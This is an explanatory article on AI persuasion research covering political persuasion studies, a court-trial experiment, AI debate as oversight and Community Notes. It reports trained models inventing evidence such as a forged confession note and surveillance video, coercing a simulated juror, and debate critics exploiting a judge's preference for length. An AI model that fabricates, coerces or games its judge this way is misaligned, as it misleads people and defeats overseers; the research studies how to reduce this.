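All the participants lived in the UK and received payment. Most stayed longer than the required two turns, but people outside a survey may not want to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. The sample didn't represent the UK population, although weighting it by age, sex and education barely changed the results on model size. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in the study.

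The effects also fade. In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o without reranking shifted opinions by 8.8 points immediately, but the shift was 3.2 points a month later. For a 200-word persuasive message, the shift fell from 6.1 points to 3.0, so the conversation's advantage over the message had almost disappeared. The researchers didn't repeat this follow-up for reranked conversations, so it is unclear whether the extra 2.32 points would last.

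### Replications and challenges in 2026

In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI persuaders using a strategy of providing information changed opinions on UK policies by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and by 5.6 points more than people who had won through a four-round persuasion tournament. These results support the finding that a model arguing from information can be very persuasive, but they don't show that information works better than another strategy.

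Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did compare strategies in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and their results challenge the 2025 study. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, they tested seven newer models on two US issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They found that the prompt for facts used by Hackenburg and colleagues had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade.

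The effect of asking for facts depended on the model. GPT-5 raised the share of participants who took its side by 20.4 percentage points with the plain prompt, but by only 11.0 points with the prompt for facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did about 3 points better with the prompt for facts, although the margins of error were wide. Across 4,790 conversations, greater use of named sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes of opinion. These results cover only two issues, rather than 707, so the average may not apply to politics in general. But the large drop for GPT-5 shows that asking for more facts can make a model less persuasive, and GPT-4.1, an earlier model, showed a smaller drop.

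*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Prompting the model to give information again worked well for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies in the second experiment at getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

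Across strategies and models, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing the petition. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A reranker trained on opinion change might therefore be poor at getting people to act, and one trained on signatures might choose quite different replies, perhaps with fewer facts.

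Neither study ranked candidate replies, so neither retests the reranker's 2.32-point gain or its loss of accuracy. But they weaken the case for information density as a general explanation of persuasion. If a newer model persuades better with fewer facts, selecting its replies for belief shift might not increase the number of claims or cause the loss of accuracy that comes from making more of them.

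## Training a persuader on court cases, with and without penalties

In the political experiments, the reranker chose among a model's drafts without changing the model. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials, using reinforcement learning with belief shift as the reward. A larger model played the juror.

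The trials took place at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had already divided the records into separate items of evidence, such as what a constable found or what the accused said on arrest. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 cases and tested on another 100. The prosecutor sees the charge and a numbered list of evidence, while the juror sees only the charge and the prosecutor's speeches. The prosecutor speaks three times, and nobody speaks for the defense. After each speech, the juror replies and reports a probability that the defendant is guilty.

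### Why a fixed list makes fabrication measurable

In these trials, the list contains all the evidence the prosecutor has. If the prosecutor mentions a second witness when the list has only one, the second is made up, whatever happened in the actual case. In an open conversation, a fact-checker who finds no support for a claim can't be sure that the speaker made it up, because the source may just be hard to find.

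Another language model, the auditor, compares the speeches with the list. It counts only specific, checkable inventions, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. It doesn't count unfair conclusions such as "he must have known." Distortions of real evidence are classed separately as misrepresentation. For example, a prosecutor might say that a witness recognized the defendant inside a shop, when the witness only saw a man of similar build near it.

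The auditor also looks for other persuasion tactics, 42 in all. Wei and colleagues class 11 of them as misaligned, or improper. Four of these distort the facts, such as by fabricating or misrepresenting information. The other seven coerce the juror, for example by making threats, impersonating an authority or telling the juror what probability to report. The remaining 31 are classed as acceptable, though people might object to some of them, such as pressing for a decision with a time limit.

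None of the 11 improper tactics covers leaving out evidence that favors the defendant.

### What the model learned from belief shift alone

If μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt and μ₃ the probability after the third speech, the reward was

μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where f is a score for following the required format. The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model argues the same case several times, and training makes the speeches that scored above the group's average more likely. The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but honesty didn't affect the reward.

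The neutral version of the juror started with a belief in guilt of 0.5, and the stubborn version started at 0.1. After 100 training steps, the average belief shift with the stubborn juror had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. An average shift of 0.86, out of a possible 0.9, left the stubborn juror about 96% sure of guilt.

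Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Almost every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one, compared with 73% when the model trained against the neutral juror. The number of different improper tactics per game grew by only a little over 25%.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, which a constable had found under a bed in their lodgings. After the prosecutor's first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness or confession. In the second speech, the prosecutor, a trained 4-billion-parameter model, described surveillance video from a pub and a note in one defendant's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." Neither was on the evidence list. A prosecutor that fabricates can use the juror's replies to find out which evidence is missing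 and then invent it.

The court-trained models also fabricated substantially more than they had before training in two tasks they hadn't trained on, and the larger model's count more than doubled. Both tasks come from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and the facts are whether it has features such as a garage or a backyard. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels using five claims, some true (exercise helps) and some false (herbal tea helps). The nutrition test had only 28 games, all built from the same five claims.

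### Honest tactics also paid

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games to see which tactics correlated with larger belief shifts, after adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and dictating the juror's belief had some of the strongest positive correlations. Several acceptable tactics also correlated with larger shifts, including logical appeal and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point for the rest).

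The prosecutor could therefore have increased its reward honestly. But the reward didn't distinguish a good argument from an invented confession, so training could favor whichever was easier to find. For a small model with little evidence, that may well be the confession. The correlations don't prove that any tactic changed the juror's belief. For example, a prosecutor might start dictating a verdict only once the juror is nearly convinced.

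### Deception or failure to notice

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model presents a fabricated claim even though it can tell that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination when the model fails to notice. To separate the two, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the model at each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

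They asked the question in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the charge, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they replayed the trial up to just before the fabrication, and the judge interrupted to ask the same question and demand a truthful answer.

Both explanations seem to apply, since the models recognized some of their fabrications as false but accepted others as true. Claims from late in training were easier to recognize as false, probably because they were more blatant. But on a fixed set of claims, models from later in training accepted more of them as true. All the models made more mistakes in the prosecutor's role.

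The test assumes that the model's answers are honest. A model trained to say whatever gets a conviction might also call an invented note genuine when the judge asks, which could explain why it made more mistakes in the role. On the other hand, a model that can identify a false claim when asked may not have checked it while writing the speech. The results are good evidence that training made the models less reliable about their own claims, but they can't show what share of the fabrications was deliberate.

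The distinction may not fit every case. In a forgery trial, the 8-billion-parameter model first wrote what would remove the juror's remaining doubt, including testimony from a handwriting expert and a bank record. It then presented these in its speech as real evidence, with item numbers. It seems to have gone from describing useful evidence to asserting that the evidence existed, without checking the list.

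### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. The first was a longer prompt that defined all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 improper ones. The second added honest demonstrations. To produce them, either the model itself or a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, argued 200 reserved cases. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers fine-tuned the prosecutor on 614 of the resulting games, all of which the auditor had found free of improper tactics.

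The third remedy changed the reward to

μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f − 0.3k,

where k is the number of different improper tactics the auditor finds in the game.

| Remedy | When measured | Fall in improper tactics, 4B model | Fall in improper tactics, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
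| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Without the penalty, the benefits of guidance and demonstrations faded quickly once training for belief shift began, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest. In one assault case, the model acting as prosecutor listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and promised to make no false claims, then presented an invented letter that it said someone had checked against estate records. The prompt defined improper tactics, but training still rewarded the belief shift that the letter might produce.

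The penalty lasted because it was part of the reward, but it limited how persuasive the models became. With guidance and the penalty, belief shift grew over training by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% when belief shift was the only reward. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations raised the penalized gains to 31.0% and 48.5%. This combination gave the best balance of the remedies tested, with results comparable to those of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

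A prosecutor trained with penalties could still win. When the smaller model, trained with the full combination, argued the case of the sailor's clothes, it relied on the hidden clothes, the defendants' denials and a remark one of them made when arrested. It did not mention a note or video. The juror's belief in the defendants' guilt rose from 0.10 to 0.35 and then to 0.82.

### Why distortion was harder to remove than coercion

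Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, while distortion was harder to remove. The same pattern appeared in the house and nutrition tasks. Wei and colleagues don't establish why, but their other results suggest some reasons.

A model can recognize coercion from the wording alone, and it can delete "you must put guilt above 90%" without changing the argument. To recognize a distortion, it has to compare a sentence with the evidence list, and these models were poor at that. Penalty training didn't significantly improve their ability to spot fabrications. Misrepresentation is also hard to distinguish from an aggressive but permitted inference, so the penalty probably gives a less consistent signal for distortion than for coercion.

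The size of the penalty may matter too. Suppose an honest speech brings the stubborn juror to 0.60, for a reward of 0.50, ignoring the format score. An invented confession brings the juror to 0.95, and after the penalty the reward is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55, still higher than for the honest speech. If the prosecutor also dictates the verdict and gains only another 0.01, a second penalty lowers the reward to 0.26. Training would then favor fabrication without coercion. Because the penalty counts each tactic only once per game, further fabrications would not lower the reward. Penalizing each fabricated claim separately would remove this loophole.

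GRPO can also cancel the penalty. If every game in a group contains a fabrication, they all lose 0.3, so the penalty doesn't change which speeches score above the average.

### Why better detection didn't produce honesty

Models may fabricate partly because they don't notice they are doing it, so teaching them to notice might help. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding a second exercise to the no-penalty training for belief shift. In the middle of a trial, the model had to say whether a given claim was true. The claims included fabrications, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and paraphrases of real evidence. The changed and paraphrased items kept the model from relying on length or style.

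The models became almost perfect at recognizing fabrications, yet they used about as many improper tactics per game as models trained without the exercise. The exercise rewarded correct answers to questions about a claim, but the reward for a speech still depended only on the juror's belief, so a model that can tell the note is invented still gains by presenting it. The penalty made the models behave better but did not make them much better at recognizing fabrications.

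This suggests that the reward mattered more than the models' ability to recognize fabrications. A good detector could still help if its verdict affected the reward, or if the system used it to discard drafts before sending a reply.

### Penalizing the listener's error

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a model to deceive less, but they penalized the listener's false beliefs instead of the speaker's tactics. They measured these beliefs by reversing the sign of the gain in accuracy defined earlier, |p − t| − |q − t|, summing over all the facts and dividing by the number of messages. The seller's score therefore also gets worse when it misleads the buyer with true statements, for example by praising the wide driveway until the buyer assumes there is a garage.

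Twenty people rated how deceptive a sample of conversations was. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with this measure and at 0.61 with a count of false statements.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task. Training lowered its score for misleading the buyer (its deception score) from the base model's 0.42 to 0.11, a drop of about 74%. The new score was 77.6% below the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. The model's score for achieving the seller's goal also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations, without reinforcement learning, lowered the deception score to 0.25 and left the seller's score at 0.52. This method worked better than the demonstrations did in the court experiment, perhaps because no later training rewarded the model for persuasion.

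Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable here too. With such an instruction, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score worsened from 0.67 to 0.75, while a Gemma model's improved from 0.48 to 0.33.

The buyer was also a language model and had no reason to suspect the seller. The simulated buyer's beliefs determine both the penalty and the measure of success, so this approach depends even more on a realistic listener than Wei and colleagues' penalty does.

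### Whether the auditor and juror can be trusted

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as both juror and auditor in the court experiment. Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement).

This check is encouraging but has gaps. The reviewers saw the auditor's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement. The games they reviewed came from untrained models and models trained with the penalty, not from the models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most. They also checked whether each tactic appeared, not how many fabrications there were. The figure of more than six per game therefore rests on the auditor, although examples like the surveillance video leave little doubt that the models invented evidence.

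The juror is a bigger problem because it was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was "always true." It therefore had little reason to question a written confession, or even surveillance video in a historical trial. A real juror would probably ask where the video came from, and a defense lawyer certainly would. In the political experiments with people, by contrast, conversations with more inaccurate claims did not produce larger changes of opinion. The court experiment shows that a model will learn to fabricate if its listener believes fabrications, but it doesn't show how well fabrication would work on people.

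Wei and colleagues also tested the remedies with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror and found similar trade-offs. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but both models may differ from human jurors in the same ways.

### How simulated listeners differ from people

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared models with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on three topics, including universal basic income. Each model received a person's background and starting opinion, read the same comments and predicted that person's new opinion. Five of the six main models, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in an additional test, showed no overall bias in either direction. But all six main models predicted changes of opinion more often than they occurred, and the predicted changes were smaller than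 the real ones.

Those six models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The correlation between their rankings and people's was between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed with one another too, so no single ranking could have matched them all. The models' failure to rank comments as people do matters more for training than an error in the average would, because the prosecutor learns to use the arguments the juror rates highly, even if people don't find them convincing.

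A simulated listener can also reward a persuader that makes no arguments. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested a persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. In one conversation, this moved an ordinary model listener's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03. The repeater ranked second of six persuaders with this kind of listener, but last with a listener that updated an explicit network of related beliefs. Moore and colleagues warn that training on an unrealistic simulator can favor the wrong strategies. They compared the rankings only across simulators, not with people, so the study doesn't show which ranking is right.

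### A ranking that changed with human listeners

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the same persuaders on simulated and human listeners. An AI operator had to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire arrived. One version of the operator had only a plain prompt, and another also received examples from earlier conversations. The third, DiPS, forecast at each turn which persuasion style was most likely to succeed and used that one. The researchers tested all three on simulated residents, then on people playing the residents, and finally on revised simulated residents.

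| Operator | Simulated residents persuaded | Human role-players persuaded | Revised simulated residents persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| Examples from earlier conversations | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| DiPS | 63% | 79% | 92% |

DiPS ranked last with the initial simulated residents but first when people played the residents. The difference was largest for Mary, a 77-year-old who lives alone with her dog. The operator with examples persuaded the simulated Mary in all three attempts but only two of the eight people who played her. DiPS failed in all three attempts with the simulated Mary but persuaded seven of the eight people.

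The samples are small, and the percentages average results across characters. In raw numbers, DiPS persuaded 44 of 54 human role-players and the plain prompt persuaded 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The role-players were also only pretending to face a fire. The evidence that the first simulation understated DiPS is stronger than the evidence that DiPS is the best method for people.

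The revised simulation had the same winner as the human test, but it isn't independent confirmation because Zhang and colleagues revised the residents after seeing how people had behaved. For example, they made a stranded van driver insist on a transport plan. They also improved DiPS's prompts at the same time.

### More realistic listeners and honesty

Wei and colleagues suggest building more realistic jurors using the work of Cheng and colleagues, who give models explicit rules for changing their minds, based on research into how people depart from ideal reasoning. A conservative juror, for instance, might move only halfway to the belief the evidence supports, going from 0.1 to 0.5 when the evidence justifies 0.9. Training small persuaders on a variety of such listeners increased the average belief change by 2.5–12% compared with training on ideal reasoners alone.

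Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, give each simulated listener a hidden psychological profile. Some listeners resist pressure and others defend a belief that is part of their identity, and repeating an argument too often makes them immune to it. They reward the persuader partly for changes in the listener's answers to private questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal. With this reward, 52.5% of conversations ended in full agreement, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without those answers.

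Neither training method includes a reward for honesty. With a realistic listener that doubts unlikely evidence, crude fabrications like the surveillance video would earn less reward, but a persuader could also learn which fabrications people believe.

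## Debate, where persuasive arguments are chosen to inform a judge

In the Old Bailey experiment, the juror heard only the prosecutor, so nobody could point out that the evidence list contained no surveillance video. AI debate adds an opponent. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one of the answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each debater tries only to persuade, so it still chooses arguments by their predicted effect on the judge. The hope is that competition will make the most persuasive arguments lead the judge to the truth.

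### Why winning might depend on being right

The case for debate starts with incentives. Each debater wins only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere, so its defender must say something false or leave out something important. An opponent with the same knowledge can find that error or omission, and the judge can check it more easily than the whole question. If these assumptions hold, a false answer is harder to defend than a true one.

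In the earlier example of the useless cold supplement, an opponent could respond to the true but misleading recovery figure by pointing out that just as many people in the comparison group recovered without the supplement.

Any of the steps can fail. The opponent may not know about the comparison group, or the judge may not see why it matters. The judge may also prefer the more confident speaker.

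### A test with hidden stories

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with language models as debaters. Each question was about a science fiction story of around 7,000 tokens and had one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Each debater made three arguments of up to 150 words. A program checked every quotation in the arguments against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

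GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidates for each argument. A scorer, also GPT-4-Turbo, then chose the one it predicted the judge would find most persuasive. The scorer had no access to the story, so it could not check the candidates against the text.

For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and responds to questions. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time and also selected its arguments with best-of-16.

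| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one with the full text. The human results come from 21 trained judges and 47 questions.

### Why selection helped in debate but not with one adviser

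Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 debaters of varying skill, which they made from four language models by changing the number of candidates and by having a model criticize and revise drafts. They gave each debater one chess-style Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted result depends only on the difference between the two sides' ratings. With a 200-point lead, the correct answer should win about 76% of the time. Raising both sides' ratings equally leaves the lead unchanged, so selection improves accuracy only if it helps the correct side more. In the tournament it did, as more persuasive debaters had a larger gap between their two ratings. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other about new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

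For a single adviser, let a be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer and b the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one. If the adviser argues for correct and wrong answers equally often, the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2. If selection raises a from 0.90 to 0.95 and b from 0.50 to 0.70, accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%. An adviser who always persuaded the judge would leave accuracy at 50%. Khan and colleagues found this pattern, with selection helping wrong advisers more than right ones. They suggest that developers had already trained the models to be honest, so the models argued well for correct answers from the start and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar result from 2024, in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate.

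Training for honesty could also explain part of the advantage that true answers have in debate. The debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, although the researchers chose plausible wrong answers to reduce this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue better for positions they already hold. Those positions are usually true on easy questions, but if both debaters share a misconception, debate might favor the misconception.

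### When the judge can see the evidence

Debate probably helped in the story experiment partly because the debaters passed on parts of a text that the judge couldn't read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage by showing the judge the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The single adviser used for comparison defended its own solution, which is fairer than making it argue for a randomly assigned side.

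The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model pairings. In those three, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judge also did less of its own checking when it had a critic. In one pairing, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a critic helps only if it can spot errors the judge would miss and the judge checks its claims.

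Debate has also made human judges more accurate in newer studies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy about COVID-19 claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used little-known scientific subjects, such as mirror life, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

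Some of the gain in the second study could have come from people losing confidence in a wrong answer and guessing, because the participants started below 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, a fall that may be due to chance.

### Training debaters on the judge's votes

Best-of-16 is fairly mild selection. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) applied much more pressure by training a Gemini model with reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics problems. Each solution's reward was the share of votes it won from a weaker judge model. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received the remaining votes. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy.

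Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, the same overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had found. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The stability matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

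But the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of at most 150 words, and they think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. They also describe two other experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar way and found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues used best-of-n instead of training and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's arguments added little.

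### Cooperation instead of competition

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether the models should compete. They collected 620 cases in which two strong models had given different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question and one answer was right. In the debates, each model defended its original answer for five rounds. In the collaborative version, each model read the other's reasoning, listed the points where they disagreed, decided which model had the stronger argument on each, and could then change its answer. A much weaker model made the final choice.

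| Help for the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers arguing independently | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |

The weak judges did no better than if they had picked at random between the two models' answers, which would have been right half the time, so the debates helped them only by narrowing the options. They did better when the two models argued separately and never replied to each other. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration, which suggests that the weak judges couldn't follow the exchange.

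Collaboration leaves the judge little to decide. The two models ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and in the cases the researchers examined, the judge almost always accepted their shared answer, so the judge offered little protection when both models were wrong. A judge who sided with the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, though a real judge may not know which model is stronger. The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest models would undermine both collaboration and debate.

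This comparison doesn't retest the benefit of selecting persuasive arguments, because the debaters sent their first drafts. A separate experiment added selection to the collaborative version. One model wrote two or four candidates per turn, and the other, told to ignore whether they were true, chose the one that most inclined it to switch answers. On 126 graduate-level science questions, the judge got 85 right without selection and between 84 and 90 with it. Selection therefore made little difference, perhaps because both models were still told to look for the right answer.

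### Whether truth persuades without an opponent

Debate would depend less on an opponent if people already found true claims more convincing than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that examined this, using two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, discussed the question with an adviser for up to five minutes, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie.

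Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and the participant couldn't tell from its past record whether it was right. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point when people had been 50% confident and about 17 points when they had been 90% confident.

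The difference came mainly from people who were confident and right. Among people who were 90% confident, the adviser was predicted to persuade 60% of those who had started with the correct answer and 77% of those who had started with the wrong one. People with some knowledge could apparently tell that something was wrong with the false advice. The advantage also required a conversation. When the adviser only stated an answer without reasons, people were no better at resisting false advice than true advice.

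This is an exploratory analysis, but it fits Hörner and Onuchic's game, in which comparison favors the truth only because the judge has some independent evidence. It also gives reason to doubt that an answer will persuade people just because it is true. People gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. They also tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and the advantage was close to zero in such cases.

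In the fourth experiment, human advisers won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap was larger for humans, but that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, skilled persuaders may depend less on being right, as Khan and colleagues found with single advisers.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

A debater can also hide an error where an opponent can't find it. Suppose the debater supports a false conclusion with a 100-step calculation in which one step is wrong. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. If it challenges a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge will find nothing wrong with that step and trust the opponent less. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Even the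 debater who wrote the argument may be unable to find the error, so giving the opponent equal ability doesn't help, and neither would asking the debater to point it out.

The paper lets the opponent estimate probabilities instead of having to name the faulty step. The opponent gives a joint probability for all the steps, so it can describe how their errors are related. In an argument with 100 steps, it can consistently say that each step is 99% likely to be correct and that exactly one is certainly wrong, which is enough to reject the conclusion. If the first debater then defends a step with another argument of the same kind, the opponent's estimate in the paper's idealized case is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of steps, or one in ten thousand for 100 steps. This is a theoretical protocol, and a human judge may find a list of probabilities much less convincing than a confident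 calculation.

A simpler response is to shorten the arguments, but this can also hurt the honest side. Kenton and colleagues note that their word limit kept the critic from winning through length but could also stop it from explaining a subtle error clearly. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the models narrow their dispute to a single point, which works only if they can find that point. The story experiment doesn't address the problem, because one quotation is often enough to settle a question about a story.

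### An opponent, quotations or feedback

Khan and colleagues tested how much the verified quotations contributed. Model judges became less accurate when debaters had no quotation tool and could only argue, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges who saw only quotations were much more accurate than those who saw both quotations and arguments, so the arguments mostly helped the debater who was wrong. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations, which may be why selecting for persuasiveness improved accuracy. When a story supports the correct answer, a passage from it is often the most convincing thing a debater can offer. On a question with nothing to quote, the same selection might favor fluent, made-up arguments.

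Quotations alone weren't enough, since model judges still reached only 54% accuracy with a single adviser who had the same tool. An adviser can quote accurately and leave out the passage that would defeat its case. Khan and colleagues found that the judges' most common mistake was failing to get such passages from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports the same problem from an earlier study with human advisers and judges. Checking quotations catches fabrication, but exposing an omission takes someone who knows what is missing and wants the judge to see it.

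Feedback, by contrast, tells people about an adviser's past answers and not about the current one. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, each adviser was either right about the first four questions or wrong about all four. On the fifth question, both kinds of adviser argued for a false answer against the correct one, which the participant was very confident about.

| | Adviser had been right | Adviser had been wrong |
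|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants never saw them | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Without feedback, four wrong answers did not reduce the adviser's influence, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people learned to distrust the bad adviser, but those with a good one were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Feedback also protected people less when they were unsure. In the first experiment, people had little confidence about the last question, and 61% still followed an adviser they had just seen get four answers wrong.

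An informed opponent therefore seems to help a judge most in being accurate about a particular answer, and checkable evidence lets the judge act on what the opponent says. Selecting the most persuasive arguments matters least. It helped in the story experiment, which had both an informed opponent and checkable evidence, but it added little in Gould and colleagues' experiment or in the collaborative one. One-sided political conversations like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study have no opponent, so the debate results give no reason to expect that selecting for persuasion there would favor the truth.

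## Community Notes and other text chosen because opposing sides accept it

Community Notes, a system on X, has people with opposing views do the judging, whereas in a debate an opponent challenges a claim in front of a judge. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful," "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful." The system shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

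Community Notes still selects text by its effect, because a note's score comes from readers' reactions. Unlike a feed ranked by engagement, which counts a reaction from anyone, it gives little weight to approval from one side alone. Twitter (now X) launched the system in 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

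### How the ratings decide

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original rating model. With "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the predicted rating of note n by rater u is

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ.

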